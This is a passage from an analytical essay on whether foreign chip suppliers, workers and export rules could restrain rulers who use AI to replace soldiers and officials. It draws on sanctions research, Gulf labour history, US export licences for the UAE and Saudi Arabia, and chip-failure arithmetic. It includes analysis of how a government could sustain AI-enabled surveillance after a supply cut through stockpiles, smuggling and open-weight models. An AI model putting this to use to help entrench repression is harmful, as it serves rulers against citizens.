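| 1992–2013, with those controls, democracies excluded | +3.6 | +4.1 |

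An increase of 1.7 points is large compared with the average risk, since coups occurred in only about 3.5 percent of observations. But a sanctioned ruler will still very probably avoid a coup in any given year. The effect also seems to fade. In a version of the analysis covering the whole period, sanctions initially raised the risk of a coup by 4.2 points, but the increase shrank by about 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after roughly six years.

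The main difficulty is that governments sanction countries that are already repressive, unstable or at war, and such countries have more coups anyway. Sometimes, as in Myanmar, the sanctions are a response to a coup. Langer deals with this by using the previous year's sanctions and by checking whether coups were already becoming more likely in the three years before sanctions began. He found no sign that they were.

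The controls for democracy, human rights and conflict are harder to interpret. Leaving them out attributes some coups to sanctions when they had other causes, but including them may hide part of the real effect, because sanctions and political conditions influence each other. Langer therefore suggests that the true effect is between the estimates in the first two rows of the table. Even that range could be wrong if he missed a relevant difference between countries. He compares countries within the same region, since many had no coups in the period, and some lasting difference between neighbours could make one of them prone to both coups and sanctions.

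The purpose of the sanctions seems to matter as well. After the Cold War, the estimated effect on coup attempts rises from 1.7 to 2.9 points when Langer excludes sanctions meant to improve human rights. Those sanctions apparently endanger a ruler less than others do, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to punish domestic abuses from abroad. Even a successful coup might not remedy a power grab, because the officers or officials who replace the ruler may be no more willing to hold elections.

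Foreign pressure can also make a ruler change course without removing him from office. Peksen (2019), in *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, found that military and single-party regimes were less likely than democracies to make concessions under sanctions. Personalist regimes, in which power depends on one leader rather than on an army or a party, conceded about as often as democracies did. His models try to correct for how governments choose which countries to sanction. Peksen suggests that personalist regimes lack the institutions to withstand sanctions. A leader who is gradually taking personal control of a democracy might therefore be easier to pressure than Myanmar's generals, at least if the sanctions threaten the people he depends on.

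The closest evidence for Myanmar comes from research on regimes that took power in a coup. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) argues that hostile reactions at home and abroad shorten their rule. It finds tentative support for the idea that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations afterwards. A single supplier government may therefore achieve less today than it could have in Pinochet's time. A supplier that leaves quietly and sells its network, as Telenor did, shows the generals little hostility.

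## Gulf monarchies that already run on foreign labour

Gulf monarchs have relied on foreigners for most of their countries' work for half a century, and those foreigners have rarely threatened their rule. If buying work from abroad frees a ruler from his own people, the effect should be visible in the Gulf. Most of these workers are labourers, drivers, nurses and office staff who live in the country, unlike chip engineers in Taiwan. But Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are now also buying AI on a huge scale, from American companies that can't deliver it without the US government's permission.

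### Living on oil income

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income from abroad, usually from oil. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in a 1970 essay on Iran, and later writers applied it to the Arab monarchies. A king who sells oil has little need to tax his subjects, so they can't threaten to stop paying and have less reason to ask how he spends the money. He can give them government jobs and cheap fuel, and pay police to deal with anyone still dissatisfied. In Sharp's terms, he gets his material resources from foreign buyers who don't need to accept his authority.

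*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) objected that most earlier studies reaching that result compared countries over fairly short periods. If a country was already autocratic for some other lasting reason when it found oil, such a comparison could wrongly attribute its autocracy to oil. Causation could also run the other way, since a dictatorship that drives away other industries may end up relying on oil.

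Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time. According to Andersen and Ross, their data ran from 1800 to 2006 and their models had country fixed effects, which remove any difference between countries that never changes. A stripped-down model of this kind is

D = a + b × R + e

where D is how democratic a country is in a given year, R is its resource wealth that year, a is a constant specific to that country, and e is everything else. If oil sustains autocracy, b should be negative. Haber and Menaldo found no systematic sign of this. Their earlier draft, Haber and Menaldo (2008), also reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with less complete transitions to democracy.

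That result weakens the general theory more than it weakens the theory's application to the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have had oil for nearly all their history as modern states and have never been democracies, so studying changes within each country can't show what they would have become without oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also took much of the profit from Gulf oil, so earlier decades might show little effect even if oil later helped the rulers.

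Gulf monarchies rely on foreign labour in place of citizens' work and on oil income in place of their taxes. Oil customers stay abroad, and a ruler who loses one can usually find another. Foreign workers live in his country, where they can stop a refinery, talk to citizens and join their protests, though he can also arrest or expel them. Foreign labour makes him less dependent on citizens only if he can keep the workers obedient, which was far from certain in the 1950s.

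### Strikes in the oil fields

Until the 1940s most immigrant workers in the Gulf came from the Indian subcontinent. *Shifting Solidarities*, a history of Indian labour in the region's oil industry, describes a series of strikes at the Bahrain Petroleum Company (Bapco) less than six years after the discovery of oil there. Indian workers coordinated the strikes with Bahrainis and other Arabs.

After the Second World War, Palestinians, Egyptians and Yemenis came in much larger numbers, and many brought Arab nationalist politics with them. Nationalism gave workers at Bapco and at Aramco, the American-run company that produced Saudi oil, a way to overcome their religious and national divisions, according to *The Collision of Oil and Anticolonial Nationalism in the Persian Gulf*. They struck on a scale new to Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government banned strikes by royal decree in 1956.

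*Monarchy, migration and hegemony in the Arabian Peninsula* (Chalcraft, 2010) places the Arab migrants within a wider opposition that included renegade princes, army officers and merchants. The monarchs were in real danger. Republicans had overthrown the kings of Egypt and Iraq in the 1950s and the imam of Yemen in 1962, and until 1971 British officials doubted that the Saudi monarchy would last. Chalcraft's later article, *Migration and popular protest in the Arabian Peninsula and the Gulf*, disputes the conventional view that migrants undermined local labour movements and stresses their contribution to the protests of the 1950s and 1960s.

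Many foreign workers in the Gulf shared a language and a political cause with citizens, so being foreign did not by itself make them obey the rulers. Together, the two groups were more dangerous to the monarchs than either would have been alone.

### Sponsorship and deportation

Chalcraft argues that from the 1970s migration supported the ruling order instead of challenging it. Employers recruited from more countries, increasingly in South and Southeast Asia, and radical Arab nationalism declined. Migrants lived apart from citizens and lost their local allies, so they could protest about pay but had little hope of changing a government. MERIP (1986), a magazine on the Middle East, described migrant workers as generally passive, although Pakistani bus drivers had gone on strike in Kuwait.

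The migrants' home governments also had more to lose, because their indebted countries badly needed the money workers sent home. This weakened them in their dealings with Gulf monarchs. They could in principle have called their citizens back, but they would have lost that income.

Gulf states control migrants mainly through sponsorship, or *kafala*. An employer sponsors a worker's residence, so a worker who loses the job may also lose the right to stay. Traditionally the worker needed the employer's consent to change jobs and, in some countries, to leave the country. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have relaxed these rules, but a foreigner who strikes still risks losing both his income and his right to stay. Andrea Wright, who studies the history of Gulf oil workers, says that workers in the Arabian Peninsula cannot form unions or strike to change their conditions, which is consistent with Saudi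 and UAE law.

Governments have also expelled people by nationality. In 1990, after Yemen refused to back the coalition against Iraq, Saudi Arabia stopped exempting Yemenis from its sponsorship rules. Hundreds of thousands had to leave, and workers from other countries took over many of their jobs. Foreigners still make up roughly three-quarters of the Saudi workforce and nine-tenths of the UAE's.

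The rules and expulsions are documented, but the rulers' reasons for choosing temporary foreign labour are harder to establish. Al-Bab (2014), a website on Arab affairs, argues on economic grounds that the local workforce was small and would have taken too long to train, so the ruling elites deliberately recruited people they could bring in quickly during a boom and send home afterwards. Marxist writers have argued that migration was a way to divide and defeat a socialist working class. Others have noted that an apolitical, transient workforce suited ruling families. Chalcraft criticises both political accounts for assuming that workers' economic position determines how they behave.

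*Crude Politics*, a study of work stoppages in Abu Dhabi in the 1960s, argues that oil companies and British colonial administrators also shaped labour policy. One can reasonably conclude that migrant labour made the monarchies safer, but the evidence that the rulers imported workers for that purpose is much weaker.

It is also hard to say how much safer the switch to Asian labour made Gulf rulers. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973, which gave them the money to win over their citizens at about the same time. They had American protection too. If Saudi citizens have been quiet since then, government jobs may be a better explanation than the hiring of Pakistani drivers.

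Bahrain offers a more direct test because it has recruited foreigners into its security forces. In 2011 it suppressed mass protests with forces that included many recruits from Pakistan and other countries, along with Saudi troops and Emirati police. These men were willing to act against crowds of strangers, as one would expect if foreigners obey a government more readily than its citizens do. But the ruling family is Sunni, most citizens are Shia, and the recruits were mainly Sunni, so religion may have mattered as much as nationality.

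### Who builds and runs the data centres

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have each entrusted much of their AI programme to a national company. The UAE's is G42, which has a cloud division called Core42 and whose shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. Saudi Arabia's is Humain, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In November 2026 Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million to expand the country's AI infrastructure, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

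| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main project | Five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Campus at Oxagon, with a first phase of 360 megawatts |
| Local developer | G42 | Humain and DataVolt |
| Planned operator | OpenAI and Oracle, for Stargate UAE | DataVolt |
| Chips approved for the national company in November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | The same |
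| National company's access in late 2026 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Licence needed |

The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) puts the expected cost of the Abu Dhabi campus at more than $30 billion. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners in Stargate UAE. The labourers who build these sites are presumably migrants working under sponsorship, like most construction workers in the Gulf. The Gulf's rulers can replace these workers much more easily than they can replace the companies that supply the equipment.

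Humain's latest order covers about 27,000 Nvidia processors, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). About 6,000 are due at the end of 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027. The full order would draw up to 84 megawatts, but Humain has set aside 50 megawatts of that for an unnamed American customer. Nebius, a foreign cloud company, has also signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon. Much of this computing power is meant for export, so its size overstates how much the Saudi government itself intends to use.

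Still, Humain's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips, already supports government work across Saudi Arabia, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Humain also uses AMD processors with Cisco networking, and Qualcomm's AI chips. This reduces its dependence on Nvidia, but it still depends just as much on the United States because all four companies are American. A refusal at TSMC's plants would also affect the Gulf.

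Nvidia remains the main supplier, so the AI programmes of both countries' absolute monarchs depend on who runs a company in California. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reported that the turmoil at Nvidia that November threatened to complicate both countries' plans.

### What American export licences ask for

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made approval of the 35,000 chips for each company conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and presented the sales as a way to promote American dominance in AI. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended publicising the requirements, which suggests they were not yet public.

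In July 2026 the US government relaxed its terms for the UAE. The new rule is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets four kinds of buyer receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces
- G42
- Core42
- eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries

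The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a new approval. Other companies can apply for the same treatment. The Commerce Department decides case by case, considering national security, foreign policy, and whether the applicant can comply with export rules and has done so in the past.

The published rule contains no human-rights condition. It justifies the UAE's better treatment by the country's help against Iran, investments in the United States and export controls. Besides easing access to chips, the rule makes more items in the American "crime control" category, such as police equipment, available to the UAE government. The United States restricts that category partly to promote human rights.

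Other American rules allow officials to consider human rights when they review a licence application. But an Emirati ministry that needs no licence doesn't go through that review. The "foreign policy" ground is broad enough that a later administration could use it against G42 over political repression. The unpublished security conditions from 2025 might also cover some abuses, though nothing in the government's public explanations suggests they do.

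Washington has been more precise about China. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million on an American scale of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later changes how it uses them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American-based computing power in third countries.

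This shows that the United States can set conditions on how a foreign data centre uses chips after they are delivered. A rule against using them for political surveillance would be harder to enforce, because an outsider can check who a customer is more easily than what a police ministry does with its own machines. But the Commerce Department has not published even a weak version of such a rule for the UAE.

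### Who can refuse a Gulf ruler

A Gulf ruler can replace one foreign worker, or all the workers of one nationality, because many poor countries want to send labour. He has no similar choice of suppliers for advanced chips, because AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals as Nvidia and China's output is still small. Washington could also bar Americans from operating Stargate UAE, as it barred them from working on advanced Chinese chips in 2022. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, which might discourage some from building in the Gulf.

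It is unclear whether G42 could become an American company just by registering in an American state or whether the UAE would have to sell a controlling stake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Experts suggest that Washington may want a share in the company, bargaining leverage, or a way out if technology leaks to China, none of which concerns how the UAE treats its citizens.

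American ownership would nevertheless reduce the ruler's control. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want computing power free from foreign jurisdiction, and an American G42 would have to let investigators with a warrant access its data. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status without restructuring the company.

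The UAE has considerable means of resisting. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and already owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also hosts American military bases, which have become more important since the war with Iran began. Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose money if G42 lost its chips, and both have influence in Washington. Remittances once gave poor countries a reason not to offend Gulf monarchs, and Emirati investment may now give the United States a similar reason.

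The war also gives the United States leverage over Gulf governments. Attacks in March 2026 hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore some of the data stored there. A government under attack needs American protection as well as American chips, so it would find it difficult to refuse a serious American demand about domestic repression.

For now, the published rules show no sign of such a demand. The UAE's armed forces could use their AI chips to track peaceful critics of the government without breaching any condition specific to the July rule, though an Emirati data centre would need Washington's permission to rent the equivalent of 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

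## How long a government's AI would outlast a supply cut

A Gulf ruler who offends Washington may lose his next order of chips, but the chips already in his data centres will keep working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that suppliers can withhold chips more easily than software. But suppliers lose most of that advantage once the chips have arrived. They then have to wait until the hardware wears out, the buyer needs more of it or, if the buyer has chip plants, those plants run short of parts.

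### How soon a cut would take effect

Installed chips fail gradually over many years. Rough estimates for Chinese plants suggest that a chip plant that lost foreign parts and servicing would probably produce less within a year or two. Finding new suppliers takes longer. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says an advanced chip plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes more. That assumes the builder can buy lithography machines. A government that had lost access to ASML would first have to develop its own machines, which could take a decade.

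A military coup would be over before a cut in chip supply mattered. Even if TSMC stopped work on the first morning, the stoppage would delay only chips that customers expected months later.

A leader who takes over gradually from within office is more exposed to a supply cut, because he may need several years, long enough to notice missing deliveries and falling output at any plants in his country. A dictatorship can last much longer. Pinochet ruled Chile for 17 years, and few of a new dictator's original chips would still be running after that long. But the dictator would also have had time to build plants or find other suppliers. He would be most vulnerable if the old chips wore out before the new suppliers were ready, so the rate at which chips fail matters a lot.

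### How fast chips fail

Critics of the AI boom often say chips last two or three years, as Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced one popular version of this claim, "three years at the most", to an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview.

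Short estimates also tend to describe how long a chip is worth running, which may be much less than how long it works. A police ministry doesn't need its chips to earn a market return, so it may keep using them for longer than these estimates suggest. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited electricity may replace a working chip because a newer one earns several times as much from the same power. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought chips could train large language models for 18 months to three years, then do lighter work for several more years.

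An old chip's price is a poor guide to what it can do for a government. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system from 128 second-hand V100s, a type of Nvidia GPU (the processor most AI runs on). The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and about $60 by March 2026. With the team's software, the system could still run a language model with 70 billion parameters at a useful speed. The team ran it for a year, with 10 percent extra GPUs to cover failures. They had first tested the GPUs and thrown out the weak ones, so an ordinary batch might be less reliable. The old chips also used far more electricity than new ones for the same work.

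Reported failure rates for larger systems vary widely. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from the American supercomputer Titan. About 4,200 of them failed over nearly seven years, or roughly 3.5 percent a year if the failures were evenly spread. Titan's chips were older and drew less power than today's, and they did scientific work rather than AI. Gulf News cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher hardware failure rate for IBM's AI systems, 2 to 5 percent *a month*.

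IBM's figure covers many kinds of server fault, not all of which mean a dead chip. But many of the faults needed repair by the vendor, and a supply cut would end those repairs too. IBM's rate can serve as a worst case, in which nobody repairs anything.

### A government with one million chips

Suppose a government has one million H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power. It loses a constant share *f* of them each year and receives no more. After *t* years it has

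N = 1,000,000 × (1 − f)^t

A rival government starts with the same amount, and its computing power multiplies by *g* each year:

R = 1,000,000 × g^t

The first government's computing power as a share of the rival's is therefore

N / R = ((1 − f) / g)^t

A reasonable starting value for *g* is 2.5. *AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This is the growth rate of new sales, but if it holds steady, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth may still be slowing, though Epoch AI says the evidence for a further slowdown is not statistically significant.

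The table shows how many chips the government would have left. The figures in brackets show its computing power as a percentage of the rival's.

| Chips lost each year | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 (40%) | 1,000,000 (16%) | 1,000,000 (1.0%) |
| 3.5%, as on Titan | 965,000 (39%) | 931,000 (15%) | 837,000 (0.9%) |
| 9%, as at Meta | 910,000 (36%) | 828,000 (13%) | 624,000 (0.6%) |
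| 22%, IBM's low figure with no repairs | 785,000 (31%) | 616,000 (10%) | 298,000 (0.3%) |
| 46%, IBM's high figure with no repairs | 540,000 (22%) | 292,000 (5%) | 46,000 (0.05%) |

At Meta's failure rate, the government would still have over 60 percent of its chips after five years. If its original chips were enough to run its police and ministries, it could probably keep the most important work going by dropping the rest. But if it started with as much computing power as a foreign rival, it would end up with less than a hundredth as much. Nearly all of that fall comes from the rival's growth, since the government would end up with about 1 percent of the rival's computing power even if no chip failed.

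Only the worst case would threaten the government's control at home within two years, and it assumes that nobody can replace a cable or take parts from a dead server. A more realistic problem is that some chips are always out of service. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research system, and projected that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with failures. To keep a million chips working, a government might have to own as many as 1.2 million.

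The five-year figures for the rival are much less reliable than those for the government. If the rival's computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, it would have the equivalent of 98 million H100s after five years. The world had about 22 million at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 was roughly 3 percent of the total. The rival might run out of electricity or chip plants long before it reached 98 million. If its computing power grew by only 50 percent a year, it would have 7.6 million after five years, and the government would still fall to about 8 percent of that at Meta's failure rate.

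Better algorithms would help the government do more with the chips it had left. If they multiply the useful work from each chip by *a* every year, its effective stock is

E = 1,000,000 × ((1 − f) × a)^t

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lowest of these rates, and with Meta's failure rate, the remaining chips would do the work of 2.7 million chips after one year, 7.5 million after two and 152 million after five. These estimates are for training, and the computing power needed to run a model may fall more slowly. Much slower progress would still offset the failures, since an improvement of 10 percent a year would make up for Meta's failure rate and 85 percent would make up for the worst rate in the table.

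The government might still get these improvements after a supply cut, because it could download open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own hardware and whose makers cannot take them back. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. If the government and its rival have the same algorithms, the percentages in the table don't change. But if the rival's algorithms improve threefold each year while the government's don't improve, the government's effective computing power falls to 12 percent of the rival's after one year.

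It is far less certain whether a million chips would be enough to replace soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues' estimate, scaled down to one million H100s, gives between 10,000 and 100 million human-level AI workers. At the low end, a ruler couldn't replace even a small army and would badly need more chips, while at the high end he could lose most of his chips and still have more AI workers than most governments have staff.

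### What the United States would need from abroad

An American president would start with far more than a million chips in the country. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. On those figures, the United States had the equivalent of around 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. A president who was no longer bound by the courts could get a million by seizing about one chip in sixteen. Most belong to a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. He would need the cooperation of these companies' staff, but most of them would be Americans working in the United States.

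| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Advanced chip plants | TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips; Intel also has plants | SMIC and Huawei make 7-nanometre chips; TSMC has over 11 times their capacity on newer processes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron has about 15% of the world market | CXMT aims to begin mass production in 2026 |
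| Advanced packaging | Mostly done by TSMC in Taiwan | Still a bottleneck |
| Stockpiles | Few spare chips, because demand exceeds supply | Limited foreign memory; Taiwanese-made dies running out |
| Main foreign inputs still needed | Taiwanese chips and packaging, South Korean memory, Dutch lithography machines, Japanese wafers and chemicals, Chinese minerals | Dutch and Japanese machines and servicing, foreign memory, photoresist and design software |

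Many of these figures come from Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of American and Chinese technology. It shows that the United States would have trouble replacing new chips if Taiwan and South Korea stopped supplying them. But that cutoff would also stop most AI growth elsewhere, because American companies design most of the chips that TSMC makes. The example's assumption that a rival keeps growing at 2.5 times a year would then be doubtful.

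China, the obvious rival, starts with about a seventh of America's computing power. If the United States received no new chips and lost 9 percent of its computing power a year, China would overtake it in about two years if it multiplied its own computing power by 2.5 each year, or in about four if it multiplied it by 1.5. Without foreign memory, China may not manage even the slower rate. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028. The United States could therefore stay ahead of China for years after a cut, unless Taiwan and South Korea began supplying China instead, which Taiwan would do only if it were desperate.

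### What China would need from abroad

China has already lost legal access to many of the best chips, so its experience is the closest real test of a supply cut. It has made up some of the loss by smuggling. Epoch estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

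Stockpiles helped too. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute says most of them used silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. A stockpile like this lets a government keep adding chips for a year or two after a cut, so its AI can still grow when foreign suppliers expect it to shrink.

China can now make more of the processors itself. Rhodium Group expects it to produce enough processor dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 even if yields are poor, and for over six million if things go well. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027.

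High-bandwidth memory is the harder limit. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in usable form as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. South Korean memory workers and their government may therefore have more influence over China's AI than Taiwan does, at least until the Chinese memory maker CXMT can make this memory in large quantities.

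Beijing may still have the computing power to control its own people. One Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is only 7 percent of the largest American site, but it is a lot for monitoring dissidents. Epoch also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. That estimate covers the whole economy, and most of the damage would fall on factories and consumers before it reached the police.

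### South Korea's response to Japan in 2019

A government can also use the time before its chips wear out to stop needing the supplier. In July 2019, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and screens. South Korean courts had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan denied that it was retaliating for the rulings.

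South Korea responded by supporting its own chemical producers so that it would need Japan less (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Japan went on approving some shipments, and the big chip plants kept running. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed paying the victims from a South Korean fund. Japan got something closer to what it wanted, but this took almost four years and a change of president, and the restrictions had given South Korea a reason to buy elsewhere.

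Learning to purify a chemical is much easier than learning to build an EUV machine. South Korea also had rich chipmakers that could test new suppliers' products, and it could still buy from the rest of the world. Its case suggests that a chokepoint in materials may not last as long as a power grab by someone already in office, but it is weak evidence about chokepoints at ASML or TSMC.

### Building plants at home

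The United States is trying to end its dependence on Taiwan by having TSMC build plants in Arizona. If each plant takes two to four years to build, one ordered on a president's first day in office might not be finished before the term ends. TSMC had sold all the capacity of its fourth Arizona plant before construction began, according to CNAS, so new plants may be meeting new demand without replacing much of what comes from Taiwan.

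Plants in Arizona would still need most of the other foreign inputs in the table, including Chinese minerals. Rhodium Group says China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and produces 79 percent of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that connect AI chips. It cites an estimate that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years.

Onshoring also changes who can refuse a ruler. An engineer in Phoenix has more power to stop production in an American plant than one in Taiwan does, but he also risks more by using it, because the American police can arrest him but not the engineer in Taiwan.

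China is trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines with its own. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of its market for chipmaking equipment, according to Rhodium Group. Sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers have been growing by 36 percent a year, while those of the five largest foreign ones have been shrinking by 3 percent. If the rest of the market followed the same trends, Chinese companies would have half of it in just over three years. But lithography machines are the hardest for them to make, and a plant can't make chips without them.

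### Automating the foreign workers' jobs

AI might let a ruler do without many of the foreign workers. Chip design looks like the easiest job to automate because it happens on computers, and the AI could run on chips the ruler already has. Fabrication is already highly automated, but people still have to work out why a process has started producing bad chips. Maintenance would probably be last, because a robot would have to work inside a tightly packed machine and would need knowledge that ASML's engineers have mostly gained through practice.

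Even a perfect robot technician would need replacement parts, such as a laser from Cymer or a mirror from Zeiss, so automation threatens the influence of foreign workers more than that of foreign firms. To stop depending on the firms as well, a government would need a much simpler way of making chips. Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term, because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. AI could shorten that, but the government would have fewer chips for the research each year while its rival had more.

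### Rulers who can't afford to stand still

The worked example treats a ruler as safe if he can keep what he has, but some rulers may need much more. The Chinese government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2029. Rhodium Group thinks this will take a huge expansion of data centres. In the United States, five large companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. If the chips stopped arriving, a president would quickly hear complaints from investors and executives whose support he might need.

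A ruler may also fear a rival with a hundred times his computing power. AI can already find and exploit unknown flaws in software, so such a rival might break into his police systems or help his opponents hide from them. This would weaken him at home much faster than waiting for his chips to fail, but it needs a foreign government willing to attack him as well as suppliers willing to cut him off.

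These arguments are strongest before a power grab, when a leader can still decide against it. He may do so if he believes suppliers would cut him off, his country would fall behind, and his backers would blame him. But China's record suggests caution, because the country has had far less computing power than the United States for years. Its leaders have complained, smuggled chips and built their own industry without loosening their control at home.

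A clear threat also gives the ruler a reason to buy chips early. At Meta's failure rate, a government that wanted a million working chips in five years would need 1.6 million now. That would be a large purchase for most countries, but the United States already has ten times as many. If the ruler did come to fear falling behind, he could try to get his supplies restored by offering something other than free elections. Taiwan, for example, might accept a firmer promise to defend it.
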